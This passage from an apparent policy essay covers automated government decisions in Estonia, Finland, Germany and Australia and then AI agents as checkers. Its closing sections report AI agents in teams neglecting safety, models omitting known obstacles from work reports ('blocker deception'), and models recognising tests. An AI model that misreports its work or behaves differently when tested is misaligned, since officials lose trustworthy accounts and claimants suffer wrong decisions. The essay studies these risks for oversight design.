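Logs and access agreements also did not stop the Financial Intelligence Unit, which looks for money laundering, from obtaining bank statements through a state register without an adequate legal basis or the account holders' consent, a 2025 inspection found. Pakosta suspended the unit's access. According to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026), the finance minister considered the suspension disproportionate, and parliament approved new rules in October 2026. The Chancellor of Justice,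 who reviews whether state bodies follow the constitution, had argued that parliament should decide who may read such statements.

### How software decides an unemployment claim

The 2019 amendment lets the unemployment insurance fund issue a decision automatically if the decision's content and circumstances make that feasible. The amendment also brought the fund into line with EU data protection law. The fund's software has granted benefits since October 2019 and refused them since February 2023. Each decision includes information on how to contest it.

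A simplified example shows what changed in 2023. Suppose the benefit requires 12 months of insured work in the past three years, and an applicant has worked for 14 months. The software reads her job records, counts the months, calculates the benefit and issues the decision, so she doesn't need to find a payslip.

A second applicant has worked for exactly 12 months, but his employer forgot to report the last one, so the software counts 11. Until February 2023 an official had to issue the refusal, and might have questioned why the job seemed to end one month short of the requirement. A call to the employer would have revealed the mistake. Now the software can refuse him without an official, and he has to notice the missing month and object.

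For 40 months, then, software could grant benefits, but only officials could refuse them. Automating grants first is sensible because a wrong grant costs the fund some money, while a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent. The fund could also have used those months to measure informal checks. It could have run its refusal software silently alongside the officials and recorded how often, and why, they granted benefits that the software would have refused.

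Claimants can correct some of these errors themselves, and a missing month is fairly easy to spot if the decision lists the months counted. A rule the designers misread is much harder to spot, because the claimant would have to know the law better than the fund does.

### Automatic decisions without AI

The Estonian government wants what it calls an AI-driven personalised state, yet people who know the system say that no Estonian service relies entirely on AI. Both can be true, because a service can be fully automatic without using AI. Counting months of work, for example, requires only fixed rules.

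By Nyman-Metcalf's count, about 60 Estonian authorities have carried out some 170 projects with an AI component. One project produced a tool that removes names from documents, and the Bürokratt chatbots answer questions on agencies' websites. These tools do part of a job, while the best-established automated decisions, such as adding a company to the VAT register or repaying excess tax, follow rules that people wrote.

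The distinction has mattered in court. Landowners and others who challenged forestry decisions in 2022 argued that nothing in the constitution allowed AI to make them. The defence was that the software used no AI and only applied clear criteria set by officials, who controlled the results. In a separate case that year, the Tallinn Administrative Court described AI as a machine's ability to imitate human thinking, learning, planning and creativity, which software of this kind does not do.

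Estonia's good record is therefore evidence about rule-based automation that draws on well-kept registers, and it offers little evidence about AI agents. The government is spending more on AI, however, and a 2026 supplementary budget set aside almost €11 million for a national AI programme, partly to make the public sector more efficient.

### The logging permits at Päraküla

The best-documented Estonian error concerns tree-felling permits. A landowner files a forest notification with the Environmental Board, and registration of the notification serves as the permit. The Board handles tens of thousands of notifications a year, and its software could issue a permit within seconds, according to *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law* by Pilving, who chairs the administrative law chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court.

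In May 2021 the software approved felling near the village of Päraküla in Pärnu County. The land was in a core area of the green network, a system of connected natural areas that spatial plans are meant to preserve. Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board* lists ten notifications covering 8.5 hectares, including 4.4 hectares of clear-cutting. ERR News' *Estonia's top court* reports four permits for clear-cutting on two properties, which are probably the clear-cutting notifications among those ten.

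The law required the Board to consider whether felling would harm the network. Because the municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting this area, the Board had to use its own judgment. But its software had no rule for green-network areas and treated the plots like any other forest, and nobody at the Board exercised that judgment.

A local environmental association, Päraküla selts, found the mistake. The landowners had no reason to complain because they had received what they asked for. The association told the court that the forest was home to 20 endangered bird species and that the Board had given no reasons showing whether it had considered them. The Tallinn Administrative Court dismissed the association's two complaints in November and December 2021, and the appeal court dismissed them too.

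The Supreme Court reversed those rulings on 28 September 2023 and declared the permits unlawful. It held that:

- an agency is responsible for the lawfulness of its software's decisions, and must make sure that the data are accurate, complete and current
- an agency may automate standard decisions that involve discretion, but an official must decide complex or atypical cases
- if the available technology cannot meet the legal requirements, a person must take part
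- the Board should have told the public about the notifications before it issued the permits

The court said that posting a notification in the information system would be enough public notice if people then had perhaps a week or ten days to object. It did not ban logging in the green network or require the Board to assess the climate effect of each felling. The Board had to pay €19,000 of the association's legal costs.

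The ruling came 28 months after the permits. If the Board issued 30,000 permits a year, its software would have issued about 70,000 in that time. Nobody has said how many of those permits were for land in the green network, but all that were lacked the same rule.

A caseworker might not have prevented this. An official who knew the district might well have recognised the forest. But two courts heard the association's arguments in full and still found nothing unlawful, so an official with a pile of notifications and no conditions in the municipal plan could easily have approved them too. Päraküla is better evidence of what designers leave out, since the duty to consider the network was vague and hard to turn into code, and the software went into use without it.

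The Board could have repaired the omission with little work by loading a map of the green network and sending every plot inside it to an official. If a tenth of 30,000 permits needed 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job.

The forestry cases of 2022 show why a general option to refer cases to an official is not enough. The Tallinn Administrative Court took reassurance from the Board's ability to move a notification from the simplified procedure to a full one, involving an official, whenever some of the parameters were unclear. At Päraküla, the software had no parameter for the green network, so no parameter was unclear. Software can refer cases that raise doubts its designers anticipated, but by definition they did not anticipate atypical cases.

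### Applications that a portal turns away

Software can also prevent a case from being opened. A man named Tammer tried to renew his weapons permit through the Estonian police's online portal, which would not accept an application without a psychiatrist's certificate. The waiting times were too long for him to get one before the deadline.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must accept an incomplete application and give the applicant time to complete it. A clerk at a counter could have taken the form and noted what was missing. The Supreme Court excused Tammer's late application for this reason. The majority did not find the portal's design itself unlawful. According to a dissenting opinion, portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them.

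The dissent has the better argument for anyone worried about hidden errors. Accepting an incomplete form is a formal check written into law, but the portal dropped it. A refused application at least leaves a decision that the applicant can appeal and an auditor can count. When the portal blocks the form, there may be no file, and the agency's figures will show that it processed every application it received. The problem comes to light only when someone is as persistent as Tammer. To find out how many others gave up, an agency could count the people who started an application, saw the error message and never came back.

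In a July 2023 dispute over school places, the Tallinn Administrative Court pointed out that somebody commissions every IT system and decides what it should do. If that description of the task is wrong, rests on wrong facts or breaks the law, the results will be wrong too, and the authority must correct them. A school authority cannot blame the algorithm or its developer. This places responsibility with the people who specify the system, the same people to whom Bovens and Zouridis said discretion had moved.

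### The 2026 act on automated procedure

Until 2026 Estonia had no general law on automated decisions, only separate permissions in the laws of each field. An earlier bill had lapsed when parliament's term ended. In June 2026 the parliament, the Riigikogu, passed bill 866 SE by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions. The bill's stated aims include speeding up proceedings and telling people why they received a decision and how they can challenge it.

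The act gives agencies a general authorisation. An agency with the power to make a decision may let software make it, without waiting for parliament to say so in the law on forests or pensions. The dispute was about how far this should go, and the answer changed as the bill progressed:

| Version | Decisions that involve discretion | Decisions that depend on a vague legal term |
|---|---|---|
| **The ministry's first draft** | Software may decide | Software may decide |
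| **The bill that reached the committee** | Only if another law provides for it | Only if another law provides for it |
| **The committee's amendment** | Only if another law provides for it | Software may decide |
| **The Isamaa party's rejected amendment** | Never | Never |

Discretion here means the law lets the agency choose between outcomes, as with felling in the green network. A vague term needs interpretation but doesn't give the agency that choice. According to committee minutes of 4 June (Riigikogu, 2026), the justice ministry thought a limit on vague terms would block automation where it was perfectly possible. The committee agreed by six votes to none, with one abstention, and rejected Isamaa's stricter version by six to one.

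The ministry's argument has some force, since nearly every law contains a term that somebody could dispute. But designers quietly make policy when they interpret those terms. Suppose a law pays a benefit to anyone who left a job "for good reason". The software needs a list of good reasons. If the list includes illness and unpaid wages but omits a violent colleague, the software will refuse a claimant whom many caseworkers would have paid, and under the committee's wording no other law has to authorise this.

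Applicants and other parties also have the right to personal contact with an official and the right to be heard, and the agency must inform them of these rights. Ilves and his co-authors left open how far such a right should go, and Estonia has now put it into its general law.

The value of a hearing depends on people knowing that something is wrong. In its opinion on the draft, the Supreme Court warned that atypical cases may go undetected and that a hearing does not prevent errors. Päraküla illustrates both points. The software had no way to recognise the plots as unusual, and a hearing would have been for landowners who wanted the permits and would have asked for quick approval.

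In the memorandum to its first draft, the ministry argued that software can handle discretionary choices that designers have standardised in advance. For example, it can decide whether to charge interest on late tax if it has data on how late the payment was and how often the person has paid late before. A person must review the result if the party asks. The ministry added that procedures run by people can be faulty too. The studies of officials support that last point, but the ministry's case does not answer the court's concern, because someone who does not know about an error will not ask for a review.

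Law scholars at the University of Tartu objected to the general authorisation itself in *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026). They argued that an official weighs the facts of a case and explains why some mattered, while software sorts the case into categories fixed in advance, so parliament should decide field by field where software may replace the official. They cited the Päraküla judgment to support the point that self-learning algorithms might need specific authorisation in some cases. They also doubted that a right to "personal contact" makes it clear that the official must reconsider the decision, and noted that the government had no plan to coordinate automation across agencies or assess its effects.

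The bill that reached the committee addressed part of this criticism by requiring a separate law before software may make discretionary decisions, and the committee kept that requirement. The faculty's foreign example was SyRI, a Dutch system for finding possible benefit fraud that a court in The Hague ruled unlawful in 2020. But the faculty's description of families who lost their benefits and their children fits the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a different system.

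The Supreme Court won a smaller change, a requirement that automated decisions carry an electronic seal. The seal proves which agency issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. Many Estonian decisions exist first as database entries, and the system creates a document only when someone downloads it, as the ministry showed the committee with a motor vehicle tax decision. A sealed copy gives a claimant useful evidence if the entry later changes. The ministry argued that existing law already covered seals and that a stricter duty might force agencies to rebuild their systems. The committee added the requirement by six votes to one, with an exception for decisions that an agency may communicate informally.

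### Why Estonia has had no known Robodebt

Better data are the most convincing explanation. Robodebt and Michigan's system both estimated when people had earned their money, because the agencies held only annual or quarterly totals. An agency that can read the original record has less reason to estimate, provided the record includes the dates it needs. Estonia also asks people for less information, so fewer of them can fail to answer a letter. In its planned personalised state, people will have to contact an authority mainly when they do not want the standard service, such as the school place their child has been given. The child will keep that place if the parents don't reply, so ignoring a message will do less harm than it did under Robodebt, when Australians who ignored the letter were given a debt.

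Estonia's small population, about 1.4 million, also affects what outsiders hear about failures, more than it affects how well the system works. A failure that affected the same share of the population as Robodebt's refunds would involve about 21,000 Estonians, and the country would almost certainly notice. A failure proportional to the Dutch scandal, counting only the parents the Dutch government has recognised, would involve about 3,500. An error of that size could go unreported for years, recorded only in Estonian-language case files, especially if each person lost only a small amount.

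Less scrutiny could also explain part of the silence. A 2024 survey found that Estonians were generally positive about automated decisions, and people who trust a system may check its results less. Sweden knows how often old income details lower benefits because its auditors checked. Päraküla reached the Supreme Court because an association kept appealing after losing twice, and few people would do the same over one month's benefit. On the day parliament passed the act on automated procedure, it raised the fees for appeals to administrative courts by an average of 200 percent, while keeping financial help for poorer people.

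However, Estonian courts have dealt with automation repeatedly, and the Supreme Court has specified what agencies must fix. In Australia, the tribunal found the fault in Robodebt in 2017, but the department kept averaging incomes for more than two years.

The kind of decision may matter as much as the data. Robodebt and MiDAS searched for people who owed the state money. Estonia mostly began with people who had asked for things such as a benefit, a tax refund or a permit, and people rarely complain about a mistake in their favour. This has started to change with the automated refusals of 2023. The Tartu scholars expect agencies to also automate supervision, for example by comparing aerial photographs with earlier records and sending out penalties.

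The new act would do little to stop a scheme like Robodebt in Estonia, because its main limit applies to discretionary decisions and the harshest rules leave no room for discretion. If Estonia had a repayment rule like the old Dutch one, software could demand the full €11,520 from the mother who was €100 short, with no further authorisation from parliament. She would have the right to speak to an official, but the official could not reduce the debt.

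## Whether formal checks and AI agents can replace informal ones

Estonia's new act includes a right to speak to an official, which is a formal check. Advocates of greenfield design can accept that caseworkers catch errors nobody told them to look for, and still argue that good formal checks would catch as many. Defenders of retrofit doubt that designers can write a check for a mistake nobody has imagined. People who think law and incentives matter most ask whether an agency will act on what its checks find. AI agents complicate the dispute because they can do things that used to require a caseworker, such as reading a letter and asking what it means.

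### Sending atypical cases to a person

The most familiar formal check leaves routine cases to software and sends the rest to an official. At Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, an official decides any case that needs further investigation or individual assessment. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes a similar arrangement at another Finnish agency, where any case that doesn't meet the conditions for automation goes to a person. This check comes before the decision, so the errors it catches never reach the claimant.

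Referring only some files to caseworkers can save a lot of work, but the number of errors they catch depends on which files are referred. In the earlier benefits office example, caseworkers read all 100,000 files and caught 1,200 of the 2,000 errors. Suppose software now refers a tenth of the files to them, and those files contain 60 percent of the errors. With more time for each file, caseworkers might catch 90 percent of the errors there, or 1,080, which is almost as many as before. If the referred files contained only 20 percent of the errors, caseworkers would catch 360 at the same rate.

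The result therefore depends on what triggers a referral. At Päraküla nothing triggered one, because nobody had given the software a map of the green network. A conflict between two records is a broader trigger, since software can detect it without knowing the cause. The KEHA Centre, a Finnish employment agency, selects some cases because a person's declaration differs from other information the authorities have. Robodebt also started from conflicts between records, so a good trigger helps only if the agency investigates properly.

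German tax law lets taxpayers refer their own returns to an official. Any return that software may assess alone must include a field for anything the taxpayer thinks an official should look at, and an entry there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A seasonal worker could use a similar field on a benefit form to explain that she earned nearly all her income in August. If 5,000 of 100,000 claimants wrote a note and each note took three minutes to read, an agency would spend 250 hours a year reading them. The field doesn't help people who don't realise their case is unusual.

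### Warning people before a decision takes effect

An agency can also tell people what it is about to decide, and on what facts, while they can still object. HMRC moved in this direction when it restarted its child benefit checks and gave claimants at least a month to reply. Advance notice catches errors the person can recognise, such as a wrong employer or a missing month of work. It rarely catches mistakes in the person's favour and is poor at catching misreadings of the law.

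Robodebt's letters show how a notice can fail. If they had listed the income the department was going to assume for each fortnight, the woman in the earlier example would have seen A$1,000 in fortnights when she had no job, and she could have objected without knowing anything about averaging.

An agency that sends notices also has to deal with people who never answer. If it treats silence as agreement, it will make wrong decisions about people who have moved or are ill. It could send those cases to an official or get the facts from the employer, but this adds to the cost. Notices also cause delay. For HMRC, an extra month of payments to ineligible families would have cost little compared with the savings. For tree-felling permits, which software could approve in seconds, the notice period that Estonia's Supreme Court had in mind would have added a week or ten days. But it would have let the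 environmental association object before anyone cut down the trees.

### Appeals that change the rule

A successful appeal can help more people than the one who filed it if the agency then reviews every case decided under the same rule. Suppose a faulty rule affects 100 people a month, 5 percent of them appeal, and the first ruling takes six months. By then the rule has affected 600 people, and 30 have appealed. The agency can help all 600, rather than only those 30, if it searches its records for every case decided under the rule. It can also protect people whose cases come later by fixing the rule.

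Automation should make that search easier, since software can record which rule produced each decision. The main burden is reopening the other 570 cases and, in a benefits agency, paying people what they are owed. This is also why an agency might prefer to treat each ruling as an isolated case, as Australia's Department of Human Services did.

Finland has made part of this a legal duty. In a report published by the Nordic Council of Ministers, Finnish legal scholars explain that people must be able to challenge an automated decision free of charge, that an official must handle the request, and that agencies must correct defects in their systems. But in tax and customs, software may decide some requests, though only those that need no individual judgment. If the original rule was wrong, software that applies it again will reject the request for the same reason.

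An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes a comparable problem in Australia. People who review certain automated assessments can't replace the result, even if they see that the formula is wrong. They can only order a new assessment by the same system.

### Running the old and new processes side by side

Before launch, an agency can run the comparison described earlier, in which caseworkers and the new system decide the same cases separately. This is the most direct way to find informal checks, because a caseworker's unrecorded phone call will show up as a disagreement between the two. If caseworkers correct one file in twenty, 1,000 files should produce about 50 such disagreements.

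The agency has to pay for both processes while the comparison lasts. The comparison will miss errors that both processes make, such as those caused by an outdated register. Rare or seasonal cases may not come up. A type of case that occurs once in 2,000 files has a 39 percent chance of appearing in a run of 1,000, and a trial that ends in June won't include the cannery's August wages.

An agency could reduce these gaps by continuing the comparison indefinitely on a small sample of cases. If officials decided a random 2 percent of 100,000 cases a year by hand, at an hour each, the work would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job. They would have to decide each case before seeing the software's answer. The work would also help officials keep their skills.

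A comparison protects nobody if managers ignore the result. The government introduced Robodebt even though averaging had already failed such a test in 2014.

### How many decisions to audit

In a random audit, reviewers re-examine decisions picked by chance. Nobody has to suspect a case for it to be reviewed, so an audit can find faults that no designer anticipated and no claimant complained about. Audits usually happen after the decision, however, so a fault may already have harmed people by the time reviewers find it.

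The number of cases needed depends on how common the fault is and how often reviewers spot it. If a share *p* of decisions has the fault, and a reviewer who sees one recognises it with probability *d*, the chance that an audit of *n* random cases finds nothing is

(1 − *pd*)^*n*

To have a 95 percent chance of finding the fault at least once, the agency needs to review enough cases, *n*, to bring the chance of missing it in all of them below 5 percent. If the fault occurs in 1 percent of decisions and reviewers never miss it, 0.99^*n* must be below 0.05, which takes 299 cases. If reviewers catch the fault in only half the faulty decisions they review, the agency needs 598.

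| Share of decisions with the fault | Cases needed if reviewers spot every fault | Cases needed if reviewers spot half |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 29 | 59 |
| **1%** | 299 | 598 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers barely depend on how many decisions the agency makes, so audits add proportionally less work at large agencies. The research assistants who audited Los Angeles debt cases averaged 14 minutes a file. At that rate, 598 files would take about 140 hours. If reviewers also contacted the employer or claimant and spent an hour on each case, the audit would take about 600 hours, roughly a third of a year's work for one full-time employee.

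An audit of this size can be as likely to reveal a fault as a whole office of inattentive caseworkers. Suppose an agency issues 30,000 permits a year and a fault affects 300 of them. If caseworkers handle every permit but report the fault only once in every 100 times they see it, they have about a 95 percent chance of reporting it at least once. Careful reviewers have the same chance after reading 299 permits. But caseworkers may also fix individual files as they go, while the audit leaves the other faulty permits in place until the agency corrects the rule and reopens them.

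An audit that finds no errors in 299 cases is still consistent with an error rate just under 1 percent, which would mean almost 10,000 wrong decisions in an agency that makes a million. The calculation assumes that reviewers miss faults at random. As with caseworkers, reviewing more cases doesn't help if every reviewer has learned the same wrong reading of the law. Reviewers who work only from the agency's own records will also repeat the mistakes in them.

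Formal checks also need to be designed around the right question. A reviewer who asked only whether Dutch officials had followed the repayment rule would have marked the mother's debt of €11,520 as correct. An audit that also compared the size of each debt with the mistake behind it would have found the problem quickly.

The checks differ most in how they would have handled particular errors. This comparison involves some judgment:

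| Error | Referral to an official | Advance notice | Appeal that changes the rule | Side-by-side run | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt's averaged income** | Yes, if the official gets dated pay records | Yes, if it lists the income assumed for each fortnight | Yes, from March 2017 | Yes, in 2014 | Yes |
| **One month missing from a job record** | Only if another record conflicts | Yes, if it lists the months counted | Corrects one case | If an official calls the employer | Only by luck |
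| **The Päraküla permits** | Only with a map of the green network | Yes, if it reaches the public | Yes, after 28 months | If officials know the duty | If reviewers know the duty |
| **A benefit too high because of an old income figure** | Only if another record conflicts | Unlikely | No, because nobody appeals | If officials check the income | If reviewers check the income |

The missing month is the hardest of these to catch without a caseworker, because an audit or appeal has no faulty rule to expose. Informal checks have their clearest advantage with mistakes that happen once, since formal checks are better at finding mistakes that repeat.

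### Limits on what software may decide

Laws on automated decisions rely mostly on referral and appeals. Finland's are among the most detailed. Since May 2023, its general rules have allowed automated decisions only through fixed, lawful rules that people write in advance, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers report. This excludes machine learning. An official must decide any case that requires individual judgment, and agencies must tell people when software has decided their case. Agencies must also document the rules and control the system's quality before and during its use.

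Germany has had a comparable limit since 2017. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, as adopted, permits a fully automated decision only if another legal provision allows it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A related provision requires agencies to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the software would not have found. The German rule is stricter than Estonia's 2026 act, which lets software interpret vague legal terms without a separate law.

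Either country's limit should have ruled out Michigan's automated fraud findings, because deciding whether someone meant to deceive takes judgment. Robodebt is a harder case because averaging was a fixed rule that left no discretion. Finnish law, however, would have required someone to document that the rule was lawful, and government lawyers had already advised that it might not be. The Dutch repayment rule would probably have passed, since the courts then agreed that the law left no choice. The Finnish rules cover only fully automated decisions, so they would not have applied to the Dutch risk model, which chose cases for officials to review.

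Finland's system relies on an official to decide beforehand whether a type of decision requires individual judgment. If that official overlooks a duty, as happened at Päraküla, software will decide cases that the law reserves for people. The board that oversees these rules is unlikely to notice. It reviews a system only when it sees a need, has little power to issue binding orders, and lost some of the oversight functions that early drafts had given it. The Finnish scholars warn that questionable judgments about what can be automated may become routine and go largely unsupervised.

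### Rights to a human and to information

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but it allows national laws with suitable safeguards to authorise such decisions. The Finnish scholars read it as requiring that people can always get human intervention and contest the result. This doesn't give people a right to have a human make the first decision, and Finland's general law doesn't either.

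Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's eligibility for public benefits. Lawmakers agreed to postpone several duties, including human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the listed uses.

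Even then, Article 14 will not cover every automated decision. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so the Act would not have covered Robodebt or Michigan's system. Article 14 is meant for systems like the Dutch risk model, whose output officials already reviewed.

People can't challenge a system if they don't know it exists. Carney, the scholar who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member, imagines another flawed scheme in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), and one of his first questions is how citizens would discover that automation was involved. The Dutch government addressed this problem by opening a public register of algorithms in December 2022. From an entry for the childcare risk model, a parent, journalist or researcher could have learned that low income raised the score, but the parent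 would not have learned that her own application had a high score or that the official reviewing it didn't know why.

### Australia's unfinished reform

Australia has debated these questions for years. In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could carry out random audits even when the agency concerned does not want to examine its own decisions.

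In a consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department (2024) counted 46 pieces of legislation that authorise automated decisions. Some include detailed safeguards, while others only grant the power. The consultation ended in January 2025, according to the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

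Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. It would make transparency, human oversight and review rights mandatory, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own safeguards, according to an article on Chaney's website (2026). The Attorney-General's Department was still consulting.

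Parliament has meanwhile considered new uses of automation. Santow and Sacher (2026) warned in June that a bill on the national disability insurance scheme would allow automated decisions with few safeguards. Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sacher wanted the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to add effective oversight and review. A government that authorises automation one scheme at a time and leaves the general safeguards for later may find that it has already built the schemes without them.

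### What an AI agent could notice

Fixed rules catch only the problems their designers anticipated, but an AI agent can sometimes catch others. In the Estonian case, an employer forgot to report an applicant's last month of work. If the applicant attached his contract, an agent could see that the job should have lasted another month and write to the employer, even if no designer had written a rule about contracts and missing months. The agent could check every claim, while an audit covers a few hundred, and it wouldn't lose concentration as Bainbridge's human operators did.

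If the agency tells the agent to contact employers about odd figures, an informal check becomes a formal one. This is mostly an improvement, because auditors can count the messages and see what they achieved. But a precise instruction covers only the oddities somebody listed, while a looser one, such as to ask about anything that seems wrong, leaves the agent to decide what is odd enough to justify a question.

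An agent that asks too often can lead to more errors than it corrects. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 draft decisions are wrong, and the agent questions 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the correct ones. It contacts 11,600 people, 9,800 of whom had correct draft decisions. If a quarter of those 9,800 don't reply and the agency treats their silence as evidence against them, it creates 2,450 new errors, more than the 1,800 it could have corrected. The agency can avoid this by leaving the draft decision unchanged unless it receives new evidence.

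Finnish law would not currently let an agent decide these claims, though that could change. In a March letter to the Estonian government, Meritähti (2026), a specialist at Finland's justice ministry, described a preliminary study of the legal conditions for using AI at each stage of a case, from opening to final decision.

### Copies with the same blind spot

Having AI agents check each other's work helps an agency much less when the agents make the same mistakes. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may misread the same rule in the same way.

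In the earlier arithmetic, an independent second check cut the missed errors from 40 in every 100 to 16. But if 30 of the 40 come from a blind spot that every copy shares, a second copy only cuts the number to about 31. Even with approvals from a hundred copies, the agency would still miss those 30.

Shared blind spots are especially dangerous when a rule is wrong. In the earlier example, caseworkers who each had a 1 percent chance of reporting a faulty rule would almost certainly expose it within 500 cases, because each case was a separate chance. A model that accepts the rule in one case may accept it in all 500. Caseworkers share training and mistakes too, but their experience differs, and one who had worked at the cannery might notice the error.

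Using models from different developers might help, although they may share much of their training text. Giving the second agent different information is probably safer. If the first agent reads the income register, the second could read bank statements or ask the employer. Even two copies of the same model could then reach different conclusions.

### Agents that leave the problem to others

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents look after safety as well in a team as they do alone. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost US$4,000, discharging one cost US$500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than US$1,000 a patient. Meeting both targets was impossible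 with the test patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Each team had a manager agent that divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent. Two less capable models had gaps of about 1 and 5 points. But when the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An agency therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or assume that a more capable model will close the gap.

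The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, discover that it was harmful, or try to fix it once they had. Differences in these behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was weaker on the news recommendation task.

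The same thing could happen with a benefit claim if one agent reads the documents, another calculates income and a third writes the letter. Each could do its part correctly without any of them checking whether a debt of A$5,850 makes sense for a woman who had no job. Informal checks are by definition outside anyone's assigned task, so agents that keep strictly to their tasks are unlikely to make them. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to a task is often sensible, because agents that take the initiative can also cause harm. For example, a benefits agent might decide on its own to ask a claimant's violent former husband about her income.

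Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat gave uneven results. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one agent to be responsible for meeting them, with the power to change any other agent's work.

That remedy resembles the redesign at Mutual Benefit Life, where one case manager took over the whole application. An agency could make one agent responsible for the whole decision and authorize it to stop a letter. This would be worth testing before a government moves half its services to agents, as the United Arab Emirates plans to do.

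The study is only indirect evidence about public agencies because its tasks were building software and writing consulting proposals. Every team used Anthropic's Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the study can't show whether mixing models would help. The study deliberately created a conflict between goals, but agencies face similar conflicts, such as between fast permits and strict zoning rules.

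### Obstacles that agents don't report

A caseworker who can't reach an employer will usually note this in the file. An official supervising an AI agent also needs to know about such problems, because they show which decisions to check. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the two models, released in November, were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

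In a benefits office, an agent might fail to open an employer's letter, decide the claim without it and report that the file is complete. The official would then have no reason to look for the letter. The research based on Colorado's training materials for unemployment claims similarly found that AI systems often presumed facts that were missing from a file. Agencies can guard against both problems by having ordinary software keep a separate log of which documents the agent opened and which messages got a reply, so that officials don't have to rely on the agent's account.

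### Testing a checker before relying on it

An agency can test AI agents thoroughly at little cost, which gives them a large advantage over caseworkers. It could plant errors in 2,000 old files and give the files to an agent. If the agent caught about 60 percent of the errors, the agency could estimate the agent's catch rate to within about two percentage points. Giving caseworkers the same test would take weeks of officials' time. The planted errors should include some that only came to light through informal checks, such as those found in a side-by-side run. Otherwise the test will measure how well the agent finds mistakes the agency already knew to look for.

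Each new version of the model needs a new test, because it may have lost an ability that the old one had. The test files also have to look like real work. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of GPT-6.2 Astra recognising when it is being tested than it had found with GPT-6 Astra. If a model checks more carefully during a test than in daily use, the measured catch rate will be too high. Mixing planted files with live claims would make the test harder to recognise, but the agency would have to remove the planted files before sending any letters or payments.

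A good test result doesn't settle who will control the agent afterwards. A manager could stop all its queries to employers by changing one line of its instructions, just as Australia's government removed every assessor's override at once. An agent might persist with a warning, as Colleen Taylor did over Robodebt, but only if its instructions allowed it. The people who write those instructions may be the same people who want to protect the savings. A law could require agents to report suspected faults directly to an ombudsman and require the agency to publish any change that makes them check less.
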